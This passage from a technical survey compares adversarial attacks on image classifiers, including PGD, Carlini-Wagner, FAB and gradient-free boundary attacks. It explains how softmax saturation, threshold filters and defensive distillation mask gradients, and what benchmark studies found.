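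Most networks compute in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. The software computes p_y by dividing 1 by 1 + exp(−m). Once exp(−m) is below 2^−24, at a gap of 16.6, the sum rounds to 1 and p_y − 1 becomes exactly zero. The rival's term stays nonzero at much larger gaps, because the format can store very small numbers. It loses precision below about 10^−38, at a gap of 87, and becomes zero at a gap of about 104. Some hardware rounds it to zero as soon as it starts to lose precision.

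| Gap | Rival's probability | Stored derivative, true class | Stored derivative, rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10^−5 | −4.5 × 10^−5 | 4.5 × 10^−5 |
| 17 | 4.1 × 10^−8 | 0 | 4.1 × 10^−8 |
| 50 | 1.9 × 10^−22 | 0 | 1.9 × 10^−22 |
| 90 | 8.2 × 10^−40 | 0 | 8.2 × 10^−40 or 0 |
| 104 | 6.8 × 10^−46 | 0 | 0 |

Some training methods use 16-bit arithmetic to save time. At that precision, the true-class term would vanish at a gap of about 8, and the rival-class term at a gap of 10 to 17.

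### Tiny gradients and zero gradients

L∞ PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny gradient does not shorten its steps, but rounding can change their direction. Suppose that in a two-pixel image, the gradient of the rival class's logit is (1, 2) and the gradient of the true class's logit is (3, −1). The gap between the logits closes fastest along the difference, (−2, 3), so PGD should lower the first pixel and raise the second. Changing each pixel by 0.1 would then close the gap by 0.5. But when the gap is between about 17 and 90, rounding removes the true-class term from the computed gradient, and PGD follows (1, 2) instead. It raises both pixels, and a step of the same size closes the gap by only 0.1.

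Once all entries of the gradient are exactly zero, their signs are zero too, and PGD stays at its starting point. With random starts, the evaluation then measures how well the model resists random noise. L2 PGD can fail sooner because it divides the gradient by its length. If the software computes that length by squaring the entries in 32-bit arithmetic, the squares of entries below about 10^−23 round to zero, so the computed length can be zero at a logit gap of only about 50.

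The gradient can vanish however close the adversarial examples are. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change any labels, so it doesn't change any minimal distances. In the earlier linear example, the true class leads by 1 − 3δ_1 − 4δ_2 and the minimal L2 distance is 0.2. If we multiply the logits by 200, the lead at the clean image is 200 and the minimal distance is still 0.2, but PGD started from the clean image cannot move at any budget.

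Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of L∞ PGD with ε = 0.031 after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, nearly every gradient entry was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits alone made the measured robust accuracy much more realistic. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* describes a similar case, in which PGD's result on a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues depended heavily on the scale of the logits and the step size.

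### Defensive distillation

The best-known defence that saturates the softmax is defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015. It uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before the usual calculation. The defender

1. trains a first network at a high temperature, such as T = 100;
2. records the probabilities it assigns to each training image;
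3. trains a second network of the same shape on those probabilities, at the same temperature;
4. uses the second network at T = 1.

Defensive distillation was meant to produce a smoother network that overfits less. During training, the softmax divides the logits by a temperature T, here 100. Training still pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger than usual. At test time T is set to 1, so the logits are no longer scaled down. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits on MNIST summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. For most images, the distilled network's probabilities for the wrong classes were so small that they rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

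Defensive distillation looked very strong at first. It cut the success rate of Papernot and colleagues' attack, which changes a few pixels by a large amount, from 95% to 0.5%. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, then tested FGSM on MNIST with ε = 0.3. FGSM fooled an undefended network on 88.03% of images, but a network distilled at T = 100 on fewer than 1.5%. FGSM takes the same sign step as L∞ PGD, so using only the gradient's sign did not prevent the attack from failing here.

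Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, repaired the first of these attacks. They divided the inputs to the softmax by T before computing the gradient, and made two smaller changes. On the distilled network, the repaired attack reached its chosen wrong label for 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. The distilled network was therefore no harder to attack than the ordinary one.

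Their later attack, the one compared with PGD here, needed no such repair because its loss uses the logits directly. It succeeded on 100% of images from both MNIST and CIFAR-10, in every norm they tried. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no robustness. Their MNIST results support this better than their CIFAR-10 results. With random target classes, the mean L2 distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST, but from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. These distances are upper bounds, so the increase may mean that the nearest adversarial examples were further away, or only that the attack was worse at finding them.

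The attacks that distillation defeated were older than PGD: the saliency attack of Papernot and colleagues, FGSM, the original method of Szegedy and colleagues, and DeepFool, which repeatedly steps to the boundary of a linear approximation of the network. People often cite this episode first as evidence of Carlini-Wagner's strength, but it included no comparison with standard PGD. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* does test PGD on a distilled MNIST network, with several step sizes and five repetitions. PGD came close to the best attack at an L∞ budget of 0.1, leaving 32.1% accuracy compared with 31.2%. Carlini-Wagner also came close in L2, with a median distance of 1.09 compared with 1.07. PGD may have worked because it needs only a nonzero gradient at one of its starting points, or because this network had smaller logits.

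The softmax did not cause every failure on distilled networks. A version of the saliency attack that used the logits directly also failed. It gave equal importance to changes in all logits, so it could reject a useful pixel because of an irrelevant change in a class whose logit was far below the largest. Dividing the logits by T did not make FGSM work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

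### Losses that survive large logits

The simplest way to protect PGD from vanishing gradients is to replace cross-entropy with the margin loss from the Carlini-Wagner attack, max_{i≠y} Z_i − Z_y. Its gradient is the difference between two logit gradients and contains no probability that could round to zero. Multiplying the logits by 200 multiplies this gradient by 200 and leaves its sign unchanged. In principle, a defender could still make the attack fail by scaling the logits so extremely that the computer cannot store the result.

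Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss to remove even this dependence on scale:

DLR = −(Z_y − max_{i≠y} Z_i) / (Z_(1) − Z_(3))

where Z_(1) and Z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 with the first class correct, the loss is −0.5. It is also −0.5 for 200, 100 and 0, where cross-entropy has practically no gradient left. Adding the same number to every logit makes no difference either. The denominator favours perturbations that raise the runner-up without also raising the third class. The formula needs at least three classes.

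In their test on 43 models defended against L∞ attacks, PGD with momentum left an average robust accuracy of 50.47% with the DLR loss and almost the same with the margin loss. Auto-PGD left averages of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. On individual models, the margin loss left up to 21 points more robust accuracy than DLR, and never more than 5 points less. These differences may not all come from saturation, since the losses also weight the rival classes differently.

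Another approach keeps cross-entropy but rescales the logits at every step. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies a loss called MIFPE, short for "minimise the impact of floating-point errors". MIFPE divides the logits by the current gap Δ between the two largest, multiplies them by a constant t, and then computes cross-entropy. Backpropagation treats Δ as a constant. With t = 1, logits of 200, 100 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 again. Unlike the margin loss, MIFPE includes a contribution from every rival class.

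The original version of MIFPE set t to 1 because that worked well in practice. Yu and colleagues instead choose the t that maximises the most important part of the gradient, so that a rounding error of a given size has the least effect. With two classes, that part is proportional to t/(1 + exp(t)), which peaks at t = 1.28, where it is only 3.5% larger than at t = 1. If nine rival classes are tied with one another, the best value is t = 2.1, which makes that part 43% larger than at t = 1.

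They report that their version beat cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR and the original MIFPE on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Rounding is a convincing explanation for the improvement over plain cross-entropy, but a less convincing one for the improvement over MIFPE, because at t = 1 the probabilities are already far from zero and 32-bit errors affect only about the seventh digit. Changing t also changes how much weight each rival class gets, which may matter more than rounding.

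A targeted attack can avoid the problem without a new loss. As explained in the section on Carlini-Wagner, the gradient of the target's cross-entropy, −log p_t, is close to its maximum size at the clean image. It vanishes only once the target's logit is far above the others, when the attack has already succeeded. But the software must compute the loss directly from the logits. If it rounds p_t to zero before taking the logarithm, the gradient is lost. That is probably why the method of Szegedy and colleagues, which is also targeted, failed on distilled networks.

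The margin loss can also fail in targeted attacks. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, tracked an Auto-PGD attack in which two classes alternated as the target's strongest rival. Lowering one raised the other, and the target never scored highest. On one defended CIFAR-10 model, at one budget, the prediction returned to the same class at least ten times for 226 of 512 images. Their replacement loss sums the leads of all classes ahead of the target, so the attack lowers them together. With this loss, Auto-PGD found 0.5% to 12.3% more adversarial examples, depending on the model and dataset.

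### Threshold filters in a hidden layer

All of these losses assume that the logits respond to small changes in the pixels. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues shows what happens when they barely do. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, examined its first layer, where each filter computes a weighted sum of neighbouring pixels and passes it through a ReLU, a function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Nearly all the filters had very small weights. The other three each had a single large weight, so that each responded to the brightness of one pixel, x:

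max(0.6(x − 0.3), 0), max(1.34(x − 0.3), 0) and max(0.86(x − 0.7), 0)

The first two output zero for any pixel below 0.3, and the third for any pixel below 0.7. Most of an MNIST image is black background, where x = 0. A small change to a background pixel leaves all three outputs at zero, so the gradient through these filters is exactly zero. Only the filters with very small weights still respond.

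The network had been trained against L∞ attacks with ε = 0.3, and the filters are a real defence against them. Such an attack can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, which is not enough to activate a filter, and lower a white pixel only to 0.7. The three filters therefore never switch between active and inactive at black or white pixels. Within this range the loss is flat but smooth, and L∞ PGD can follow its gradient.

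An L2 attack can concentrate its budget on a few pixels. Raising one black pixel to 0.5 uses an L2 length of 0.5, and a budget of 2 is enough to raise 16 pixels by that amount. This would activate the filters at all 16, but the gradient at the clean image contains no information about which pixels to choose.

A two-pixel model shows how both PGD and Carlini-Wagner get stuck. Let both pixels be black, and let the true class lead by

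1 − 4·max(x_1 − 0.3, 0) − 0.5x_2

The nearest adversarial example in L2 is at about (0.54, 0.07), a distance of 0.55 from the clean image. At the clean image, the loss's derivative with respect to x_1 is zero, so L2 PGD raises only x_2. With a budget of 0.7 it ends at (0, 0.7), where the true class still leads by 0.65. Even at x_2 = 1, the lead is 0.5. Carlini-Wagner's margin loss has the same zero derivative, so the attack also changes only x_2 and fails for every value of c. Rescaling the logits does not help, because the derivative stays zero at any scale.

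On a real image, random starts help little in L2. A random perturbation of length 2 typically changes each of the 784 pixels by about 0.07. Only about one start in a hundred would raise any black pixel above 0.3.

An evaluator can distinguish the two problems by computing the gradient of the margin loss. If this gradient is clearly nonzero where the cross-entropy gradient is zero, the softmax is saturated. If it is also almost zero, the cause is earlier in the network.

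### Distances on the threshold network

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, attacked the network of Mądry and colleagues with many methods. One of them, the Boundary Attack, uses no gradients. It starts from a misclassified image and takes random steps along the decision boundary towards the clean one, and it needs only the model's predicted label. The table gives the median L2 distances:

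| Attack | Undefended network | Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 1.2 | 9.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Iterated gradient steps | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| The same, with estimated gradients | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Smallest distance from any L2 attack | 1.1 | 1.4 |

On the undefended network, the gradient attacks and the Boundary Attack gave very similar distances. On the defended network, iterated gradient steps (PGD without the random start) gave a median distance 3.4 times that of the Boundary Attack. DeepFool did worse than random noise, a clear sign that the gradients it used were misleading. Estimating the gradient from small trial changes to each pixel helped somewhat, perhaps because some changes were large enough to activate a filter.

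Adversarial training in L∞ appeared to make the network about four times as robust in L2 when only gradient attacks were used. The Boundary Attack reduces the improvement to about a quarter. Mądry and colleagues had reported a median L2 distance above 5. When Schott and colleagues counted the changed pixels, the adversarially trained network was less robust than the undefended one, with a median of 4 pixels needed to fool it, compared with 9.

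Tramèr and Boneh's account explains why PGD works so well on this network in L∞, because only the L1 and L2 attacks need to cross the thresholds. Other researchers had suggested that gradient attacks fail on it simply because its gradients are much smaller, but Tramèr and Boneh object that this does not explain PGD's success in L∞. They also plotted the loss in the plane containing PGD's perturbation and one from a gradient-free attack. The loss looked like a flight of steps, and the successful direction was at right angles to the one PGD had explored.

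The thresholds also affect comparisons between models in L∞. At ε = 0.3, the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 88% accuracy under all the L∞ attacks that Schott and colleagues tried, while their own model, Binary ABS, kept 77%. Binary ABS turns every pixel black or white, with the cut-off at 0.5, and then picks the digit class that would most plausibly have produced the image. But the median distance to an adversarial example was 0.34 for the Mądry network and 0.44 for Binary ABS. The Mądry network's accuracy therefore fell from 88% to about 50% as ε rose from 0.30 to 0.34, and at 0.35 Binary ABS was clearly ahead. An evaluator who tested only at 0.3, the budget used in training, would have ranked the Mądry network higher.

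### Does Carlini-Wagner do better here?

Carlini-Wagner's logit loss avoids softmax saturation, but the attack still follows gradients from a starting point near the clean image. On the threshold network from *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, its median L2 distance was 3.24, more than twice the 1.4 that the Boundary Attack had found. Poor tuning is unlikely to be the reason, since the evaluators tried up to 96 settings per image and repeated each run five times. DDN, the attack with a moving radius, reached 1.59. When the attacks had to reach a chosen wrong class, the medians were 4.79 for Carlini-Wagner and 2.22 for DDN.

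The best attack in that comparison does use gradients, and reached 1.15, or 1.70 with a chosen class. It succeeds because it computes them at the boundary, which it reaches from a misclassified image. Like the Boundary Attack, it then moves along the boundary towards the clean image, but it uses the gradient to find the boundary's direction. In the two-pixel example, it could start at (1, 0), where the first unit is active. A line search towards the clean image finds the boundary at (0.55, 0). The gradient of the lead there is (−4, −0.5), which is enough to find the nearest point. Carlini-Wagner approaches from the clean image's side and never reaches the region where the first pixel has a gradient.

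Carlini-Wagner's 3.24 is still lower than the 4.8 for iterated gradient steps, but the two figures come from separate evaluations with different tuning. Tramèr and Boneh compared L2 PGD and Carlini-Wagner directly, on 1,000 MNIST images with a budget of 2. PGD used 100 steps and 40 restarts. They trained the networks themselves, and the one trained in L∞ had learned the same kind of threshold filters. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column counts an image as broken if any of the three attacks succeeded:

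| Training | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Boundary Attack | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.0 | 10.4 | 31.0 | 8.5 |
| Against L∞ attacks | 78.1 | 78.4 | 14.0 | 11.3 |
| Against L1 attacks | 53.0 | 52.0 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Against L2 attacks | 74.7 | 74.5 | 81.7 | 71.8 |
| Against the strongest of the three for each image | 75.7 | 71.8 | 59.7 | 56.0 |

On the threshold network, PGD and Carlini-Wagner each overestimated robust accuracy by at least 67 points, and their results differed by 0.3 points. On the ordinary, L1-trained and L2-trained networks, they were again within a point of each other, and both beat the Boundary Attack. Carlini-Wagner did noticeably better than PGD only on the remaining network, where it was still 12 points behind the Boundary Attack.

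*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* reports a similar tie between PGD and Carlini-Wagner over a wider range of tests, covering six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models at five L2 budgets each. Model accuracy under PGD with 100 restarts was on average 9.5 points higher than under the best attack in each test, and under Carlini-Wagner it was 9.7 points higher. The largest gaps were 64.8 points for PGD and 65.4 for Carlini-Wagner. The paper identifies the L∞-trained MNIST network as the model on which PGD failed.

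The network in the last row of the table was trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, yet it still learned thresholds that keep PGD from finding its weaknesses. Adversarial training favours anything that makes the training attack fail, including masking the gradient. L2 PGD left the L∞-trained network with 78.1% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for the network trained specifically against L2 PGD. The L2-trained network could thus have done better on its own training objective by learning the same thresholds, but it did not learn them, and it remained robust under the Boundary Attack.

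## How far each attack is from the true nearest example

Even with informative gradients and well-chosen steps, an attack can miss the nearest adversarial example. Measuring how much it overestimates the distance requires the true minimum, which an exact solver can compute for very small networks. Carlini and colleagues did this for an MNIST network and an adversarially trained version of it. The original network had 24 hidden units per layer and about 20,000 weights, and classified 97% of the digits correctly. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on ten test images, targeting each of the nine wrong classes, which gave 90 cases per network and norm.

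They then improved each result with Reluplex, a verification program for ReLU networks. Given an image, a target class and a distance, Reluplex either finds an adversarial example within that distance or proves that none exists. They started with 0 as the lower limit and the distance found by Carlini-Wagner as the upper limit, then bisected until the two were within 0.001 of each other. The table covers the cases where this search finished. Its last column averages the improvements in the individual cases, so it differs from the change in the average distance.

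| Network and norm | Finished | Carlini-Wagner | Exact minimum | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Reluplex timed out on the other cases, which tended to have more distant adversarial examples. On the ordinary network in L∞, Carlini-Wagner's average distance was 0.063 over all 90 cases, which implies about 0.078 for the 52 unfinished ones. Nobody knows whether the attack was equally accurate on the unfinished cases. For the ordinary network in L1, only six cases finished, which is too few to support any conclusion.

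In many cases, the error was much larger than the average, with the nearest example 30% or 40% closer than the one Carlini-Wagner had found. For one image of a 9, attacked in L∞ on the adversarially trained network, the nearest example was 21% to 47% closer, depending on the target class.

Carlini-Wagner measured the effect of the defence more accurately than the distances themselves. In the 35 L∞ cases that finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimal distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Carlini-Wagner's average rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The two factors are close because the attack overestimated the distances on both networks by a similar proportion. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, training brought the nearest adversarial example closer, by 12.8% on average.

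Carlini-Wagner's 12% error on these tiny networks may not hold on larger ones. On the full-size MNIST threshold network from the last section, Carlini-Wagner's median L2 distance was 2.8 times that of the best attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*. The exact-solver study did not test PGD, so we have to judge PGD's error by comparing its distances with those of other attacks.

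### Local optima

Carlini and colleagues attribute the remaining error to local optima. Suppose an attack can change only one pixel of an image, from 0.5 to 0.5 + δ. The target class trails by 0.4 − δ as long as δ is above −0.02. Below −0.02, the target starts to catch up, and it draws level at δ = −0.1. The nearest adversarial example is therefore at a distance of 0.1, but the gradient at the clean image points towards a brighter pixel. Carlini-Wagner follows the gradient and finds an example at a distance of 0.4. PGD with a budget of 0.2 goes the same way from the clean image and finds nothing. The gradient is accurate, but it describes the loss only close to the image, and the nearest example lies beyond a small rise in the loss.

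Any start below −0.02 leads to the nearer example. When Carlini-Wagner uses several starting points, it draws them from a ball whose radius is the smallest distance found so far, here 0.4. With only one pixel, 47.5% of these starts lie beyond the rise. With more pixels, the share is far smaller, because the length of a random step is spread over all of them. A random L2 step of length 0.4 typically changes each pixel of an MNIST image by 0.4/√784, or 0.014. If the other 783 pixels have no effect and we ignore the limits on pixel values, about 8% of such starts lie beyond the rise. On a CIFAR-10 image, the typical change is 0.007 and the share is 0.3%.

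This fits Carlini and colleagues' observation that a small step from the clean image towards the true nearest example was enough for gradient descent to converge to it. Steps in random directions did not help significantly. If the attack did badly on an image for one target class, it often did badly on the same image for others, because the gradient at first led away from the nearest example for most targets.

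Random starts can be more useful on other networks. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, PGD left the MNIST threshold network with 68.2% accuracy with one start and 36.4% with 100, at an L2 budget of 2.5. Even the lower figure was far too high, since the best attack left 0%. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at an L∞ budget of 8/255, 100 starts lowered the accuracy only from 30.5% to 29.6%, while the best attack left 23.3%.

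*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* reports a larger benefit from repeated runs across six models. PGD and Carlini-Wagner each performed about 4% worse with one setting than with the best of eight for each image. Also cutting the number of runs from five to one increased the loss to between 15% and 19%. Repeated runs therefore helped more than tuning did, although gradients are misleading on some of the six models, and a new start is unusually valuable there.

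### Choosing the target class

An attack can also head for a class whose boundary is further away than another's. Carlini and Wagner measured how much the choice matters by attacking with different targets. These are the mean L2 distances that their attack found. For ImageNet, they looked for the easiest and hardest targets among 100 randomly chosen classes:

| Dataset | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
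|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

Aiming at a random class instead of the easiest one increases the distance by 29% on MNIST and triples it on ImageNet. The distance nearly doubles on CIFAR-10, but this overstates the effect because the network misclassified about 20% of the clean images, and these count as distance 0 for the easiest class. Without them, the mean distance for the easiest class would be about 0.21 instead of 0.17.

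Untargeted attacks usually move the image towards the runner-up class, which is a better target than a random class. But the runner-up on the clean image may not be the class with the nearest boundary, as the earlier example with classes B and C showed. Attacking every wrong class avoids this mistake, but it takes nine runs per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. A common compromise is to target only the few wrong classes with the highest logits.

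### The original comparison

When Carlini and Wagner introduced their attack, they compared it with earlier ones on the same networks, mainly DeepFool in the case of L2. Their attack's mean L2 distance for the easiest target was 1.36 on MNIST, compared with 2.11 for DeepFool. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.17 and 0.85, and on ImageNet 0.32 and 0.91. The large gap is unsurprising because DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point and does not try to move closer to the original image. Carlini and Wagner did not test gradient steps with an L2 projection, so their L2 results do not show that their attack beats PGD.

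In L∞ they did include PGD's forerunner, the basic iterative method, under the name "iterative gradient sign". They searched for the smallest ε at which it succeeded, so the comparison doesn't suffer from the fixed radius. Each cell gives Carlini-Wagner's mean distance first and the iterative method's second:

| Dataset | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.23 / 0.26 |
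| CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 / 0.0078 | 0.013 / 0.014 | 0.019 / 0.023 |
| ImageNet | 0.004 / 0.004 | 0.006 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.03 |

The two attacks found examples at similar distances on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-10's easiest targets the iterative method's examples were 15% nearer. Carlini and Wagner therefore slightly overstate their result when they say their attacks found closer examples in every norm and on every dataset. The Carlini-Wagner attack had its clearest lead on hard ImageNet targets. It also succeeded every time on those targets, while the iterative method failed on 1% or 2% of the images.

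The iterative method's coarse step may have affected these results. The step was fixed at 1/256, or 0.0039, which is half the distance the method found on CIFAR-10's easiest targets and about equal to the distance it found on ImageNet's easiest targets. Carlini-Wagner's shrinking threshold can also make a distance up to 11% too long, but that is too little to explain why its mean distance on CIFAR-10's easiest targets was 18% longer than the iterative method's.

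In the original evidence, the lead is large in L2, where the comparison is with a quick attack that does not minimise the distance. In L∞, where the comparison is with an attack much like PGD, the lead is small and in one case reversed. Both the size and the sign of the gap therefore depend on the norm and the attack used for comparison.

### An attack that follows the boundary

*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* provides a better reference point for both attacks. It introduces the attack, mentioned in the last section, that starts from an image of another class and follows the decision boundary towards the clean image. From the current point x_k, the attack looks for the step s that solves

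minimise ‖x − x_k − s‖ subject to 0 ≤ x_k + s ≤ 1, b · s = m and ‖s‖₂² ≤ r

Here b is the gradient of the margin between the two classes, m is the change in the margin needed to put the point back on the boundary, and r limits the length of the step. The attack solves this small problem exactly and then recomputes the gradient at the new point. It minimises only the distance, so it needs neither PGD's fixed ε nor a constant like Carlini-Wagner's c to weigh distance against loss.

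The evaluators tested six models on 1,000 images each. They judged the L∞ attacks by the accuracy left at one budget per model, chosen so that the best attack left roughly half the images correctly classified, and the L2 attacks by their median distance:

| Network | L∞ accuracy: PGD | L∞ accuracy: boundary-following | L2 distance: Carlini-Wagner | L2 distance: boundary-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
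| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 60.1% | 49.1% | 3.24 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, provable defence | 76.5% | 69.5% | 2.78 | 1.62 |
| MNIST, distilled | 32.1% | 31.2% | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 57.1% | 57.0% | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet, logit pairing | 53.3% | 42.5% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 51.0% | 37.0% | 0.14 | 0.13 |

PGD and Carlini-Wagner were both nearly as good as the new attack on the distilled MNIST network and the CIFAR-10 network, but clearly worse on the other two MNIST networks. The results seem to favour Carlini-Wagner over PGD only on ImageNet, where Carlini-Wagner's distances were about a tenth too long and PGD overestimated accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points.

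However, an error in accuracy is hard to compare with an error in distance, because where the robustness curve is steep, a slightly longer perturbation can lower accuracy by many points. The ImageNet budgets were also extremely small. For the undefended network, ε was 0.0006, less than a sixth of the difference between neighbouring levels in an ordinary 8-bit image. Perturbations that small exist only in floating-point numbers, and saving the image in the usual way would erase them.

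### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

PGD and Carlini-Wagner did run in the same norm in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, which compares them with a minimum-norm attack called FAB. At each iteration, FAB

1. estimates the distance to each rival class's boundary by dividing the gap between the logits by the dual norm of the gap's gradient, and picks the nearest class;
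2. finds the points on that approximate boundary closest to the current point and to the clean image, within the pixel limits;
3. moves to a weighted average of the two, with at most a tenth of the weight on the clean image's point, and overshoots slightly to get across the boundary;
4. saves the new point if the model misclassifies it and it is the closest so far, and then moves a tenth of the way back towards the clean image.

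The first step helps FAB choose which class to move towards. In the earlier example, where the true class led B by 0.4 − δ and C by 1 + 10δ, an untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack moved towards B. FAB estimates a distance of 0.4/1 = 0.4 for B and 1/10 = 0.1 for C, so it moves towards C. These estimates are exact only if the logits are linear, so FAB can still end in a local optimum. It also needs a gradient for every class, which takes a lot of computation on ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes. A targeted version therefore aims at one likely class per run. This version gave better results than the standard one in almost all tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but worse results on MNIST.

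The next table gives accuracy in per cent at one L2 budget for each of six networks. Carlini-Wagner used 40 values of c with up to 10,000 iterations each, PGD used 150 steps per start, and FAB used 100 starts of 100 iterations:

| Network | L2 budget | Carlini-Wagner | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 100 starts | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.5 | 8.8 | 9.8 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| MNIST, trained in L∞ | 2.5 | 53.8 | 68.2 | 36.4 | 0.0 |
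| MNIST, trained in L2 | 2.5 | 46.4 | 45.6 | 37.6 | 39.2 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.3 | 21.6 | 24.8 | 23.6 | 20.6 |
| CIFAR-10, trained in L∞ | 1 | 22.8 | 35.0 | 33.8 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-10, trained in L2 | 1 | 21.6 | 35.4 | 33.0 | 21.0 |

Averaged over all the L2 tests, PGD and Carlini-Wagner were about equally far behind the best attack, as the last section reported, but which of the two was stronger depended on the network. With 100 starts, PGD was much stronger than Carlini-Wagner on the MNIST network trained in L∞, and much weaker on the two defended CIFAR-10 networks at large budgets. Excluding that MNIST network, Carlini-Wagner left accuracy an average of 1.4 points higher than the best attack did, and PGD left it 3.5 points higher.

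At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, accuracy under PGD and Carlini-Wagner differed by less than a percentage point on both defended networks. At 1.25, the network trained in L∞ had 12.0% accuracy under Carlini-Wagner and 33.2% under PGD. Accuracy under PGD barely changed between budgets of 1 and 1.25, so the attack seems to have had no effect on about a third of the images. A saturated softmax would produce this plateau, since PGD used cross-entropy while Carlini-Wagner and FAB used logits. The published results do not include a test of this explanation.

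PGD did better on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. With ten starts, it was the strongest attack in 14 of 15 L2 tests and 13 of 15 L∞ tests, though it beat FAB by an average of at most 1.5 points. Carlini-Wagner is missing from this comparison because the available code was incompatible with the models.

### Ranking attacks at equal cost

AttackBench, the benchmark of Cinà and colleagues, gives every attack the same number of model evaluations. Its score, called optimality, compares an attack's robustness curve with that of the ideal attack described earlier, which combines the best results of all the attacks. Let A be the area under the curve of the attack being tested, A∗ the area under the ideal attack's curve, a the clean accuracy and ε_0 the smallest budget at which the ideal attack leaves no image correctly classified. Then

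optimality = (a · ε_0 − A) / (a · ε_0 − A∗), with both areas taken from 0 to ε_0

An attack that breaks no image within ε_0 scores 0%.

The scale makes errors look small. If three images have ideal distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, then ε_0 is 0.5, and an attack whose distances are all 10% too long scores (0.39 + 0.28 + 0) / (0.4 + 0.3 + 0), or 95.7%. Adding a fourth image with an ideal distance of 2 raises ε_0 to 2 and the score to 98.5%, although every distance is still 10% too long. The ideal distances are only upper bounds, so even a score of 100% would not prove that an attack had found the nearest examples.

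The limit of 2,000 passes per image includes PGD's search over ε and Carlini-Wagner's search over c. These are the average scores over the five CIFAR-10 networks, in per cent, for the implementation with the best average:

| Attack | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | 92.9 | 97.5 |
| Auto-PGD, several target classes | 92.2 | 97.6 |
| Basic iterative method | 88.3 | 94.6 |
| PGD | 83.0 | 93.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 81.8 | 63.0 |
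| FGSM | 38.2 | 62.9 |

In L2, PGD and Carlini-Wagner score almost the same, and DDN ties with Auto-PGD for first place. In L∞, Carlini-Wagner scores 30 points lower than PGD and the same as FGSM, which needs only 20 gradient computations for its whole search. Part of this gap comes from one network, on which Carlini-Wagner scored 0.6%. On the other four networks, it averaged 79%, compared with 92% for PGD.

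The choice of library affects these rankings. Across five libraries, the average L2 score ranged from 55% to 83% for PGD and from 65% to 82% for Carlini-Wagner. ART's version of Carlini-Wagner computes the gradients of two logits separately, so it uses two backward passes when one would be enough and completes fewer iterations.

Some of the low scores may also be wrong. On the undefended network, the Torchattacks version of Auto-PGD made one forward pass, computed no gradient and "succeeded" only on the 5.2% of images the network already misclassified. By the definition above, it should score 0%, but the published table lists its score as 66.2% in L2.

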